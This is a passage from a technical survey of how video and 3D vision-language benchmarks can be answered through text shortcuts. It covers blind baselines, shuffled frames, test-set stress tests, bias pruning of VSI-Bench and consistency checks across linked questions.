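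The typical blind margin over chance doesn't rise steadily with release date. The median is 14 points for benchmarks from 2023, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026. The evidence is stronger for a problem with many recent benchmarks than for a lasting trend.

### What captions and shuffled frames reveal

In the frame-level caption test, a captioning model described each of 32 frames without seeing the question, and Claude Opus 5 answered from the descriptions. Among the 78 benchmarks with complete frame-level results, captions came within 5 points of the reference on 23, while a single frame did so on 8.

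A high score from captions differs from a high blind score because a caption contains information from the video. It means that a written summary is enough to answer the questions, much as a list of objects was enough for Chat-Scene on ScanQA. This is mainly a problem for benchmarks meant to test details a caption would leave out, such as exact movements or the layout of a room, and may be acceptable for those meant to test recognition of objects or events.

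Among the 51 benchmarks with complete results at the order level, models kept a median 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled and 78% when they saw only a tenth of the video. These ratios also include lucky guesses. For example, if a model scores 60% on the full video and chance is 25%, keeping 96% of that score means keeping 93% of the part above chance, and keeping 78% means keeping only 62%. Seeing the whole video therefore matters more than it appears from the raw ratios, but frame order still matters little on most benchmarks.

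Many questions don't depend on order. For example, a shuffled video tour of a flat still shows what colour the sofa is. Song and colleagues nevertheless apply every level to every benchmark, so the 38 that remain have met a stricter standard than testing what they claim to test. Of the 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning, 7 reached the order level, and on 6 of those, shuffling reduced accuracy by at least a quarter.

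VSI-Bench, whose questions are about indoor spaces, does fairly well on these tests. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 40% without the video, 34% with one frame and 60% with 32 frames. A single frame seems to mislead the model, perhaps because it shows only some of the objects the question is about. Shuffling the frames lowered the model's score to 51%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept only about 54% of its accuracy. Order should matter, since some questions are about when things came into view.

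### The questions that resist the attacks

Song and colleagues built a new benchmark, also named Video-Index, from 840 questions that were especially hard for their attackers. Nine open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0% with the video. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% from a fixed set of frames and 70.6% when it could use tools to inspect the video, while GPT-6-Astra reached 79.3% with tools. Human volunteers scored 55.0%.

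The open models' blind scores were between 1.4% and 7.5%, below what random guessing would normally achieve on multiple-choice questions. They are this low because the selection favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which also creates part of the gap between blind and full scores. Even so, GPT-6-Astra's rise from 18.7% without the video to 79.3% with it is too large to come from wording, and shows that the strongest models can make good use of the video.

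### Counting questions instead of benchmarks

In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) checked individual questions for shortcuts rather than whole benchmarks. They ran six tests on 24,416 questions from 14 video benchmarks, with three models per test, and flagged a question if all three models in any one test answered it correctly.

| What the models received | Questions flagged | Share of all questions (%) |
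|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 2,751 | 11 |
| Transcript of the sound | 1,685 | 7 |
| Captions of the frames | 6,703 | 27 |
| Middle frame only | 5,882 | 24 |
| Frames in random order | 8,280 | 34 |
| Frames matched to the text one by one | 4,309 | 18 |

Many questions failed several tests. After manual checks, 11,332 questions remained, so the procedure removed 54%. The paper describes the removed questions as solvable "without visual input or temporal context", which could be misread as meaning that none of them needed the video. Only 11% of the questions could be answered from the text alone by all three models. Most of the others needed something from the video, though not necessarily the whole video in the right order.

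Requiring three correct answers limits the effect of lucky guesses. With chance at about 26%, three random guessers would all be right on 1.7% of questions in one test, and six such tests would flag about 10%. The paper also reports a much looser count, which requires only one correct answer from any model and classes 92.7% of questions as "solvable". That figure means very little, because 18 independent random guesses would include a correct one for more than 99% of questions.

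The manual checks reveal a weakness in the shuffling test. Of the 1,758 questions that only the shuffling test flagged, reviewers judged that 804 did require knowing the order of events. One asks what a baseball umpire did after the second ball. A model may have guessed the answer or inferred the order from the content of the frames. Success with shuffled frames is therefore weak evidence that a question doesn't require order, and this also applies to the 96% median in *Video-Index*.

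On the questions left after filtering, most models scored close to chance, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.7%. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that current models struggle with video. But the filter removed questions that Qwen3-VL and Eagle2.5 answered correctly, which partly explains those two models' low scores.

A better test of the filter is whether the remaining questions depend more on finding the right moment in the video. The team gave Eagle2.5 the correct time segment for 2,945 questions. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions that had passed the filter, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on those with a shortcut. The second group had less room to improve, but its errors also fell by a smaller proportion, about 13% compared with 24% in the first group. The filter therefore seems to favour questions that require finding the evidence.

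### Why the audits disagree

The three audits can classify the same benchmark differently. On Video-MME, a general video benchmark, Song and colleagues report a score of 56.7% without the video and 70.2% with 32 frames. Without the video, the model keeps 81% of its score, or 70% of the part above chance, so Video-MME is highly guessable by the measure in *Mirage*. But it passes the text level of *Video-Index* because the 13.5-point gap is well above the 5-point margin.

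Both readings are correct. The ratio measures how much of a score the text could explain, while the break rule tests whether a blind model could pass for one that sees the video. A developer who wants to know whether 70% on Video-MME indicates good vision should look at the ratio. The benchmark can still catch a model that ignores the video, since such a model would score well below one that uses it.

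Singla and colleagues seem to contradict *Mirage* more directly. They took 540 images with their original questions from 21 public benchmarks, covering charts, documents, scenes and mathematics. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them. The researchers conclude that almost none of the questions can be answered from text alone.

Several differences could account for this. Asadi and colleagues tested frontier models on mostly multiple-choice questions. Singla and colleagues withheld the images only from smaller open models and had a language model grade the answers. Singla and colleagues also drew on benchmarks about reading text in photographs and documents, where the wording of a question rarely reveals the answer.

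The blind scores are also too low to trust. They are below chance for four-option questions, so the models probably often declined to answer or received no options. GPT-4o-mini's blind score on SQA3D was misleadingly low in a similar way. Blind fine-tuning on the 21 source benchmarks would show whether their answers are hard to guess.

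## Learning the answers from the test set's own text

Blind fine-tuning can show how predictable a benchmark's answers are, but it needs training questions, and VSI-Bench and CV-Bench have only test questions. In their Test-set Stress-Test, Brown and colleagues therefore train a text-only model on some of a benchmark's test questions and answers, then measure how well it answers the rest. After this training, the model's score rises by more than ten points on both benchmarks. The patterns it learns may also inflate the scores of models that never see the test answers, depending mostly on those models' training data.

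### The stress test step by step

The procedure is a standard cross-validation:

1. Split the test questions at random into five equal parts, or folds.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold without any image or video, and score each answer.
4. Start again from the untrained model with a different fold held out, until every fold has had its turn.
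5. Average the scores over all the questions.

Each question gets a score from a model that was not trained on its answer. Brown and colleagues call this the question's bias score. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numeric question, it is the mean relative accuracy (MRA) of the model's answer, the same metric that VSI-Bench uses. MRA is the share of ten limits (5%, 10% and so on up to 50%) that the answer's relative error falls within. If a sofa is 200 cm long and the model answers 176 cm, the error is 12%, which is within eight of the ten limits and earns 0.8.

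The score after training on the test set is used here to evaluate the benchmark, and the designer hopes it is low. It would normally be worthless as a measure of the model. The language-model version of the test fine-tunes Qwen2-7B with LoRA. The team also scores the model without fine-tuning, to separate its prior knowledge from what it learned from the test set.

| Benchmark | Untuned, no images | After training on the other folds | Gain (points, before rounding) |
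|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.2 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.6 |

MMMU has university-level questions with images from many subjects, and learning the answers to some of them doesn't help a model answer the rest. But GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, which Brown and colleagues attribute to knowledge from earlier training. A small gain on the stress test therefore doesn't mean that a benchmark's questions require the images, so designers also need to test a strong model without them.

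The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported much larger gains of 33 points on CV-Bench, 31 on VSI-Bench and almost 9 on MMMU. The figures in the table come from the October 2026 revision, but they also depend on details of the set-up. Reruns on CV-Bench gave gains of about 13 to 18 points. The CV-Bench gain also depends on the scoring rule, because the untuned model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. The team gave such answers the credit of a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that would come from the model learning to answer with a letter.

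Some of the gain comes from learning which answers are common. The majority baseline on VSI-Bench is 34.0%, so learning the common answers could account for about half of the rise from 24.7% to 42.7%. On CV-Bench, the untuned model already scores above the majority baseline of 43.1%, so overall answer frequencies probably explain less of the gain. The revision puts chance on CV-Bench at 41.8%, up from 33.3% in the first version, which is plausible because many of the questions have only two options.

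### Which words give the answer away

The language model's gain shows that the text helps, but not which part of it. Brown and colleagues therefore also ran the test with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the questions by simple features of their text, such as the kind of object or how often an option was correct in the other folds. The forest scored 56.1 on CV-Bench and 43.0 on VSI-Bench, fairly close to the language model. It trains quickly, and researchers can see which features its predictions depend on, but they must write suitable features for each benchmark.

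VSI-Bench has 953 questions that ask for an object's longest dimension in centimetres. Without the video, the forest scored 61.4% on these, compared with a majority baseline of 29.9%. It relied almost entirely on one feature, the average size of the same kind of object in the other folds. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, and beds average 216.1 cm with a standard deviation of 17.2 cm. The average is a poor guess for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

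A list of average sizes can compete with models that take the video as input. *SpatialDuet* (Tran Thanh, 2026) lists published scores of 43.8% for GPT-4o and 64.1% for Gemini-1.5 Pro on these questions. The forest had an advantage over both because it learned its averages from the benchmark's own answers.

The counting questions are also predictable, because more than half of them have the answer 2. MRA gives partial credit, so answering 2 scores 0.4 when the true count is 3. If half the answers were 2 and a fifth were 3, always answering 2 would score at least 58%.

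In CV-Bench, 64 of the questions about which object is closer to the camera involve books, and the books are closer in 60 of them. Choosing the books whenever a question mentions them is therefore nearly always right and requires only the question's text, while the rule based on height in the picture requires at least the objects' bounding boxes.

Some of what the forest learns is specific to individual videos, because random folds can put questions about the same video in both the training and test data. If one answer reveals that the door appears before the sink and the sink before the bed, it helps with other questions about the order of objects in that video. When the team kept all the questions about a scene in the same fold, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, less than 5 points above the majority baseline. Most of the loss was on questions about order of appearance,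 while the patterns in sizes and counts remained. The language model's gain barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. A model that answers each test question separately can't learn from other answers, so the scores from grouped folds are more relevant to it.

A badly designed feature can also inflate the forest's score. For a question about books and a lamp, for example, a feature might record how often this question's correct answer was also correct for that pair in the other folds. Computing that feature requires looking up the correct answer. If books are usually closer, a value of 0.94 means the answer is "books" and a value of 0.06 means it is "lamp". Brown and colleagues exclude such features from their scores. They recommend shuffling the correct answers in the held-out fold and checking that no feature changes.

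### Do the patterns affect models that never see the test answers?

A model that has never seen VSI-Bench's answers cannot learn that more than half of the counting answers are 2. For models without related training, it is therefore partly right to object that the stress test exposes a weakness no model can exploit without training on the test set. The untuned Qwen2-7B scores about 9 points below the majority baseline on VSI-Bench, so it gains little from the benchmark's answer statistics.

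But many high-scoring models train on similar questions about other rooms. To see what models learn from this training, Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions from the training portions of the three scan collections behind VSI-Bench. They used the benchmark's templates for every question type except route planning, then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video-language model, on the questions.

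After tuning, the model's score rose by 20.1 points with the video, from 37.0 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. The gap between the two scores therefore grew by only about one point, from 11.2 to 12.4. The training questions contained none of the test answers, but they came from similar rooms and the same templates, so they shared many of the test set's patterns. The improvement in vision may have been larger than one point, because the tuned model might use the video even on questions it could guess. Still, a 20-point rise on VSI-Bench is weak evidence of better spatial understanding if the score without the video rises almost as much.

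In *Beyond 3D VQAs*, Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave untuned models some of the patterns directly. They averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's answers and put these averages in the prompt. For example, they told the model that the average room measures 20.5 square metres. The table gives MRA scores, in per cent, for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with and without the averages, and for VLM-3R, which had been trained on spatial questions. All three setups included the video.

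| Question type | Untuned model | Untuned model with averages | VLM-3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 47 | 64 | 69 |
| Room size | 24 | 38 | 67 |
| Distance between objects | 14 | 61 | 49 |

On object size, the averages closed 17 points of the 22-point gap between the untuned model and VLM-3R, so much of VLM-3R's advantage there could come from having learned typical sizes. On room size, they closed only 14 points of a 43-point gap, so most of VLM-3R's advantage there probably comes from the video or from more detailed patterns.

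The distance result is harder to explain, since the average size of a sofa is little help in estimating how far it stands from the door. The untuned model's distances may have been in entirely the wrong range, and the numbers in the prompt may have corrected this. Because the averages came from the test answers, the experiment shows how much this information helps on VSI-Bench, but not how much of it models normally have.

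How widely a pattern holds affects which models can use it. Beds are about two metres long in most homes, so a model can learn this from almost any source and use it on VSI-Bench without training on similar data. But a model would need to train on CV-Bench or very similar data to learn that books are almost always the closer object.

### Removing the most predictable questions

Once every question has a bias score, a designer can remove the ones that are easiest to guess. Brown and colleagues' procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, works as follows:

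1. Run the stress test on the remaining questions to get a bias score for each.
2. Remove a batch of questions with high scores, if necessary balancing the batch across groups.
3. Repeat both steps on the questions that are left.
4. Stop after removing a preset number of questions, or when the highest remaining score falls below a threshold.

The scores need updating because each removal changes the answer frequencies. Suppose the answer is 2 for 55 of 100 counting questions, 3 for 25 and 4 for 20. Removing 40 of the twos at once leaves 15 twos, 25 threes and 20 fours, so the best guess is now 3, which is right 42% of the time. If the procedure removed smaller batches and recomputed the scores after each one, it could stop removing twos before they became rare.

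Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version of VSI-Bench. They first described it as the output of Iterative Bias Pruning, but in the revised paper they explain that they used hand-written filters and set a quota for each question type by hand. The filters removed 54% of the questions, leaving 2,362 of 5,130. The table shows how different ways of removing questions affect the vision-blind gap of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B.

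| How questions were removed | Removed (%) | Vision-blind gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 12.4 |
| At random | 54 | 12.4 |
| Automatically, with numeric and multiple-choice questions ranked separately | 19.5 | 12.4 |
| Automatically, with uniform removal across question types | 54 | 14.1 |
| Automatically, with the hand-set quotas (two runs) | 54 | 14.5 and 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters (VSI-Bench-Debiased) | 54 | 16.7 |

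Removing questions at random leaves the gap unchanged, so the gap is wider on VSI-Bench-Debiased because of which questions the filters removed, not how many. The automatic procedure also works, but less well, and only when it ranks questions within each type.

Many patterns remain in the debiased set. The tuned model scores 48.7 on it with the video and 32.0 without, down from 57.1 and 44.7 on the full benchmark. The share of its score that it keeps without the video falls only from 78% to about two thirds. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the reduced set, so they don't know whether the filters created new patterns.

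Their results for seven models support the view that related training matters most. After filtering, the gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S and 4.3 for the tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, which had the highest blind scores on the full benchmark. For the other five models, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points. Filtering thus mainly affects comparisons between models that have learned the benchmark's patterns and models that have not.

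The questions selected for removal also depend on the diagnostic. The team removed 200 questions using the language model and 1,000 using the forest. Only 68 questions were in both sets, while random selection would give about 39. Those removed using the language model were mostly about counting and order of appearance, and almost none were about object size. This is probably partly because the team ranked questions for the language model by how much the score rose with training. A model that can already estimate the length of a bed has little left to learn from the test set. The forest starts without such information, and the team ranked questions for it by the bias score itself. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

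### Scores on the debiased set

VSI-Bench-Debiased lets researchers check whether an improvement remains after some of the shortcuts are removed. Tran Thanh ran this check on SpatialDuet, which combines two existing models without changing their parameters. One is Cambrian-S-3B, which was trained on a large set of spatial questions, and the other has an encoder for 3D geometry. For each question type, SpatialDuet gives more weight to the model that did better on a separate set of labelled questions.

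On the 2,459 VSI-Bench questions held out for testing, SpatialDuet scored 64.28% and Cambrian-S-3B scored 57.41%. Tran Thanh re-scored the same predictions on the 1,160 of these questions in the debiased set. The scores fell to 56.46% and 49.72%, but SpatialDuet's lead barely changed, from 6.87 points to 6.74. The lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on the patterns the filters removed.

This is weaker evidence about the scores themselves. SpatialDuet contains Cambrian-S-3B, so any shortcut the smaller model has learned can raise both scores and cancel out in the comparison. Room size, one of eight equally weighted question types, also accounts for about half of the lead on the debiased questions. Part of this improvement comes from a scale, fitted to other VSI-Bench answers, that corrects for Cambrian-S-3B overestimating room areas by about 20%. The result for relative direction is better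 evidence of spatial ability, because the lead grew slightly, from 9.7 to 10.5 points, and the model with the geometry encoder contributes most of the answer.

A small drop on the debiased set is harder to interpret without a blind score. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models' scores each fell by 6.3 points, from 62.7 to 56.4 and from 63.3 to 57.0, and presents these small drops as evidence of genuine spatial understanding. But in Brown and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score also fell by 6.3 points, although its blind score on the full benchmark was only 27.0. The comparison is rough because Brown and colleagues average over questions, while the official score, as *ReTAC* (2026) describes it, weights the eight question types equally.

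The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the easy share rose from 22% to 55%. A model's score can therefore change between the original and filtered versions for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

Some recent systems score well even on the debiased set. The system in *World As a Program* (2026), which reasons with programmable 3D representations, reached 67.1% on distances between objects and 84.8% on relative direction. Text patterns alone probably don't explain these scores, since the tuned blind LLaVA-Video-7B scored only 32.0 across all question types. Testing the *World As a Program* system blind on those two question types would be a more direct check.

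Removing predictable questions doesn't correct wrong reference answers. *ReVSI* (2026) traces errors in VSI-Bench's answers to noisy 3D reconstructions and shows that many questions become unanswerable when a model receives too few frames. With one frame-sampling method, only 432 of the 565 counting questions had a correct reference answer. Wrong answers are often hard to guess from the text, so questions with wrong answers tend to get low bias scores, and pruning may keep them and increase their share of the benchmark.

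## Whether answers to related questions agree

A model can get any single answer right by luck, even on a benchmark with few predictable questions. Several teams therefore use sets of linked questions about the same spot or the same objects. A model that knows the layout should get every answer in a set right, while a model guessing with a 50% chance on each of four questions would do so in only one set in 16. Current models get few whole sets right, but so would any model with low accuracy, however it reaches its answers. The useful comparison is with the number of sets the model would get right if its answers were unrelated to each other.

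### The same question facing four ways

In their 2026 study of 3D-LLMs, Ma and colleagues turned the observer on the spot and repeated the question. If someone in an office faces a trash can, with a whiteboard on their right and a table behind them, the answer to "What is on my right?" is the whiteboard. If they turn to face the whiteboard, the answer becomes the table. Only the description of the situation and the correct answer change between the two versions.

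The original questions come from Real-3DQA, a version of SQA3D without the questions that blind models tend to get right. GPT-4o-mini wrote the turned versions from a list of the room's objects and their directions. Reviewers corrected or dropped the invalid ones, about 5% of the output, which left 750 sets of four. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to look for situations in which the answer changes, so a model that ignores the direction and repeats one answer can rarely get more than one question in a set right. Some 3D-LLMs may do this, since LEO's score on SQA3D barely fell when the situation description was removed.

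GPT4Scene, the best of the five models tested, got at least one question right in 55.5% of the sets but all four in only 0.5%. Ma and colleagues take this steep fall as a sign that the models can't keep their spatial reasoning consistent across viewpoints. To summarise a model's results, they average the shares of sets with at least one, two, three and four correct answers. They call this the Viewpoint Rotation Score:

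VRS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) / 4.

This metric is the same as ordinary accuracy, although they describe it as stricter than the standard metrics because it penalises inconsistent answers. A set with three correct answers counts towards P₁, P₂ and P₃, so each correct answer adds one. The sum is the average number of correct answers per set, and dividing it by four gives the share of all questions answered correctly, which is 18.2% for GPT4Scene.

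A consistent model and an inconsistent one can therefore get the same score. A model would score 18.2% if it answered every question correctly in 18.2% of the sets and none in the rest. It would also score 18.2% if it repeated one answer within each set and got exactly one question right in 72.8% of the sets and none in the rest.

The four separate shares are more informative. If each answer is right with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of at least one correct answer in a set is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and the chance that all four are correct is p⁴. With p at 18.2%, these are 55% and 0.1%. The table shows the reported percentage of sets, followed by the predicted percentage. The predictions, which are not in the paper, assume this independence and use each model's average accuracy as p.

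| Model | Accuracy | At least 1 right | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4Scene | 18.2 | 55.5 / 55.2 | 14.3 / 15.4 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| LEO | 14.3 | 46.9 / 45.9 | 8.1 / 10.0 | 1.6 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| Chat-Scene | 12.9 | 43.3 / 42.5 | 7.1 / 8.4 | 1.2 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| 3D-LLM | 9.6 | 33.2 / 33.3 | 4.1 / 4.9 | 1.1 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Chat-3D v2 | 6.6 | 23.2 / 23.9 | 2.7 / 2.4 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

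The predictions are close for all five models. The fall from 55.5% to 0.5% is roughly what an accuracy of 18.2% would produce by itself, so it adds little evidence of inconsistency. The sets also show little sign of shared layout knowledge, which would have made a model's correct answers cluster in the same sets. GPT4Scene slightly exceeded its prediction, completing about four sets instead of one.

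A close match doesn't prove that the answers are unrelated. Repeating one answer spreads the correct answers thinly across sets, while knowing some of the layouts concentrates them, so the two effects could partly cancel. But the last column limits how much knowledge this could hide. A model that knew what lay in all four directions, and could use that knowledge, would answer every question in the set correctly. Unless many of the reference answers are wrong, GPT4Scene did this in at most about 0.5% of the sets.

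Some of the failures may come from errors in working out the observer's rotation rather than in understanding the room. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tests models on text-only rotation problems. Qwen3-VL-32B solved 96.6% of them when it reasoned before answering, but Llama-2-7B-chat solved only 18.9%. LEO and Chat-Scene are built on Vicuna-7B, a language model of similar size and age to Llama-2-7B-chat, so they might locate the whiteboard correctly and still get its new direction wrong when the observer turns.

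On questions about whether an object is present, 3D-LLM scored 44.2%, ahead of GPT4Scene's 36.5%. Ma and colleagues suggest that 3D-LLM's way of encoding individual points preserves useful local geometry. But if these are yes/no questions, random guessing would score about 50%, better than all five models. The averages also imply that there are only about 50 such questions, or 2% of the test.

### Rewording the question or reversing the video

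Other tests make a change that should not affect the answer. When Huang and colleagues reworded a sample of SQA3D questions, 16% of PQ3D's answers went from right to wrong. If PQ3D had answered about half of the original questions correctly, it lost roughly a third of its correct answers. Some wrong answers may also have become right, so average accuracy could have fallen by less than 16 percentage points.

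Li, in *Probing VideoLLMs for 3D Awareness*, asked the same questions with the video frames in reverse order. This shouldn't change answers about the colour of a cabinet or its position above a cutting board. The accuracy of LLaVA-Video, a model trained on ordinary video, changed by less than a percentage point, even though many individual answers changed. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one order, it got 15.8% wrong in the other.

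These tests are better at detecting unstable models than models that guess. A blind model would pass the frame test perfectly because it never receives the frames, and a model that guesses from a keyword can give the same answer after any rewording that keeps the keyword. Question sets in which the correct answer changes, such as those with a turning observer, are better for detecting guesses.

### Three questions about each object

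Huang and colleagues built Beacon3D around objects instead of viewpoints, with three questions and three grounding descriptions for each of 837 objects in 30 scanned rooms. The questions about one object might ask for its colour, its shape and what stands next to it. The team left out objects that are hard to single out in words, such as one of several chairs around a table, and two reviewers checked every annotation. When other people answered a sample of the questions, about 95% of their answers were correct, compared with 62% on ScanQA.

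The per-question score is the average grade a language model gives the answers, rescaled as in OpenEQA. The per-object score is the share of objects for which all three answers earn at least 4 out of 5. Most of the 3D models in the original paper score between 28% and 46% per question, but less than 9% on the stricter per-object measure. The paper attributes the drop to poor understanding of objects and sensitivity to wording.

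Much of this drop is also arithmetic. If the three answers were unrelated, the per-object score would be close to the cube of the per-question score. The cube is approximate because a half-right answer adds to the per-question score, but the object still counts as failed. The table applies this estimate to results for ScanNet rooms, in per cent. It includes newer results from Li and from *CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), whose system looks up evidence about an object before answering.

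| System | Source | Per question | Per object | Predicted per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ3D | Huang and colleagues | 27.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 3D-VisTA | Huang and colleagues | 35.3 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| SceneVerse | Huang and colleagues | 40.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Chat-Scene | Huang and colleagues | 45.8 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o with a written object list | Huang and colleagues | 57.1 | 20.2 | 18.6 |
| SceneCOT | Hu and colleagues | 58.9 | 23.2 | 20.4 |
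| CARE-3D, best version | Hu and colleagues | 65.6 | 26.5 | 28.2 |
| LLaVA-Video | Li | 67.2 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| GS-Reasoner | Li | 68.5 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Per-object scores have risen about as fast as expected from the improvement in single-question accuracy. Apart from 3D-VisTA, no system answers all three questions correctly for many more objects than it would if its answers were unrelated. This is weaker evidence against layout knowledge than the rotation result, because the three questions can concern different properties, and a model may identify an object's colour without encoding what is behind it.

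In grounding, by contrast, PQ3D picked a correct object for 76.1% of descriptions and got all three full descriptions right for 57.2% of objects, well above the 44% expected if its success on each description were independent (0.761 cubed). The 76.1% also includes shorter, easier descriptions such as "chair", so the real excess is probably larger. PQ3D can evidently find some objects reliably from different descriptions, but this doesn't carry over to question answering, where it has the lowest per-question score in the table.

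Small differences between papers mean little here. Li used GPT-5 as the grader, and the original paper used GPT-4. Hu and colleagues list Chat-Scene at 53.6% per question and 14.0% per object, much higher than in the original paper. Their ScanNet label is also inferred from their GPT-4o scores, which exactly match the original ScanNet results. *Loc3R-VLM* (2026) reports 62.4% overall on the same rooms.

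Comparisons within one paper are safer. Li tested LLaVA-Video and six models that add 3D information to video models, five of which started from LLaVA-Video. Across all three scan collections in Beacon3D, LLaVA-Video scored 62.0% per question and 22.9% per object. Five of the six 3D-aware models scored 4 to 9 points lower per question, and the sixth, ROSS3D, matched it. Most of the six had trained on ScanQA, SQA3D and similar data, and Li concludes that they overfitted to those benchmarks.

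The results by collection support this. GS-Reasoner slightly beat LLaVA-Video in ScanNet rooms, which its training data covered, but scored 40.9% to LLaVA-Video's 53.9% in MultiScan rooms. LLaVA-Video achieved the best overall result in the study, 63.2% per question and 26.0% per object, after extra training on 36,000 video captions that describe where objects are.

### Right answers about the wrong object

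Beacon3D also links each question to a grounding description of the same object. If a description mentions "the gray chair next to the corner table", a question can ask what colour the chair next to the corner table is. A model that answers from the scene should be able to find the chair. Huang and colleagues first tried this pairing with PQ3D, using ScanRefer descriptions they had rewritten for clarity. The table gives each result as a percentage of all question-and-description pairs.

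| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right object found | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Wrong object found | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

PQ3D answered correctly in 54% of all cases, but in 14% of all cases it answered correctly with the wrong object. The team counts these as shortcuts, and they make up about a quarter of the correct answers. In another 24% of cases, PQ3D found the right object but answered wrongly, which shows a separate weakness in answering questions.

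In the same figures, PQ3D answered correctly 63% of the time when it found the right object and 39% of the time when it didn't, so finding the object helped, or at least went with better answers. But the 39% also suggests that a quarter may be too low an estimate of the share of correct answers that came from shortcuts. If PQ3D could guess equally well on the questions where it did find the object, guessing would account for another 25 points of its accuracy, bringing the total to 39 of its 54 points. The experiment can't show whether it guessed on those questions.

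On the full benchmark, the link between finding the right object and answering correctly looks weaker. Close to half of the correct answers came with the wrong object, and close to half of the wrong answers came with the right one. If both shares were exactly half, there would be no link, because a model would find the right object equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are widespread in 3D question answering.

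However, a model that answers correctly but fails at grounding may not be using a shortcut. Grounding and answering are separate tasks, and some models handle them in separate parts of the network. A version of LEO that the team adapted for grounding found the right object only 14.3% of the time but scored 41.1% on the questions. This test would count most of its correct answers as shortcuts, but the team attributes the poor grounding to how they added that ability. They left LEO out of the linked analysis and acknowledge that performance on the grounding task is only a proxy for any grounding that happens during question answering. A model could also pick the neighbouring gray chair by mistake and still get the right colour from the scene.

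Finding the right object also doesn't prove that a model used it to answer. Hu and colleagues trained a model to request a picture of the relevant object before answering, then replaced the returned picture with a fixed placeholder. When asked where a pillow was, the model answered that it was on a bed whether it received the real picture or the placeholder. This answer was correct in one room and wrong in another, where the pillow was on a sofa. A test that pairs grounding with answering would have passed the model in the first room.

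### The same relation in both directions

If a lamp is left of a desk, the desk is right of the lamp. Zhang and colleagues built ScanReQA from such pairs, which they extracted from ScanQA's questions with a language model and had annotators check. Each of its 1,104 sets has four questions. For the lamp and the desk, they ask:

- what is left of the desk
- what is right of the lamp
- where the lamp is relative to the desk
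- where the desk is relative to the lamp

Each relation appears as often as its reverse, so a model can't gain by favouring "left" over "right". A model gets credit for a set only if all four answers are correct.

Text-only models completed 3.5% of the sets on average. They received the written list of the room's objects, so they weren't blind models. Models that received video frames but had no training on 3D tasks averaged 5.5%. Frames helped the stronger models more. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 4.6% with the list to 9.2% with frames, and GPT-5.4 rose from 4.0% to 7.3%. GPT4Scene, which had trained on 3D tasks, scored highest, at 12.2%.

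The 3D-LLMs averaged 6.3%. The next table compares their full-set scores with the fourth power of their single-question accuracy, as in the rotation test. The last column gives single-question accuracy with all scene input masked. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Single questions | Full sets | Predicted full sets | Single questions, no scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | 43.5 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 21.7 |
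| Chat-Scene | 36.9 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 28.8 |
| 3D-LLM | 35.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 27.3 |
| LL3DA | 24.1 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat-3D | 23.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 23.9 |

Every model completed at least three times as many sets as it would if its answers were unrelated. Correct answers therefore cluster within sets, unlike in the rotation test. Correctly locating the lamp and the desk would produce this clustering, but so would sets that are easy to guess as a whole. For example, a model can guess that a picture is above a bed and the bed is below the picture without seeing the room.

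Guessing is a serious possibility. Without any scene (last column), Chat-Scene still answered 28.8% of the single questions correctly, more than three quarters of its normal score, and Chat-3D did as well as usual. LEO lost half of its accuracy, so it is more likely to be really using the scene. Scoring the models without a scene on full sets of questions would help show how much of the clustering comes from typical arrangements.

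Zhang and colleagues also found that the 3D-LLMs answered the reversed questions much less accurately than the original ones. They conclude that the models don't infer the reverse of a relation from the relation itself. Familiar wording may explain part of the difference, since the original questions come from ScanQA, a benchmark that several of these models had trained on.

### How label errors affect full-set scores

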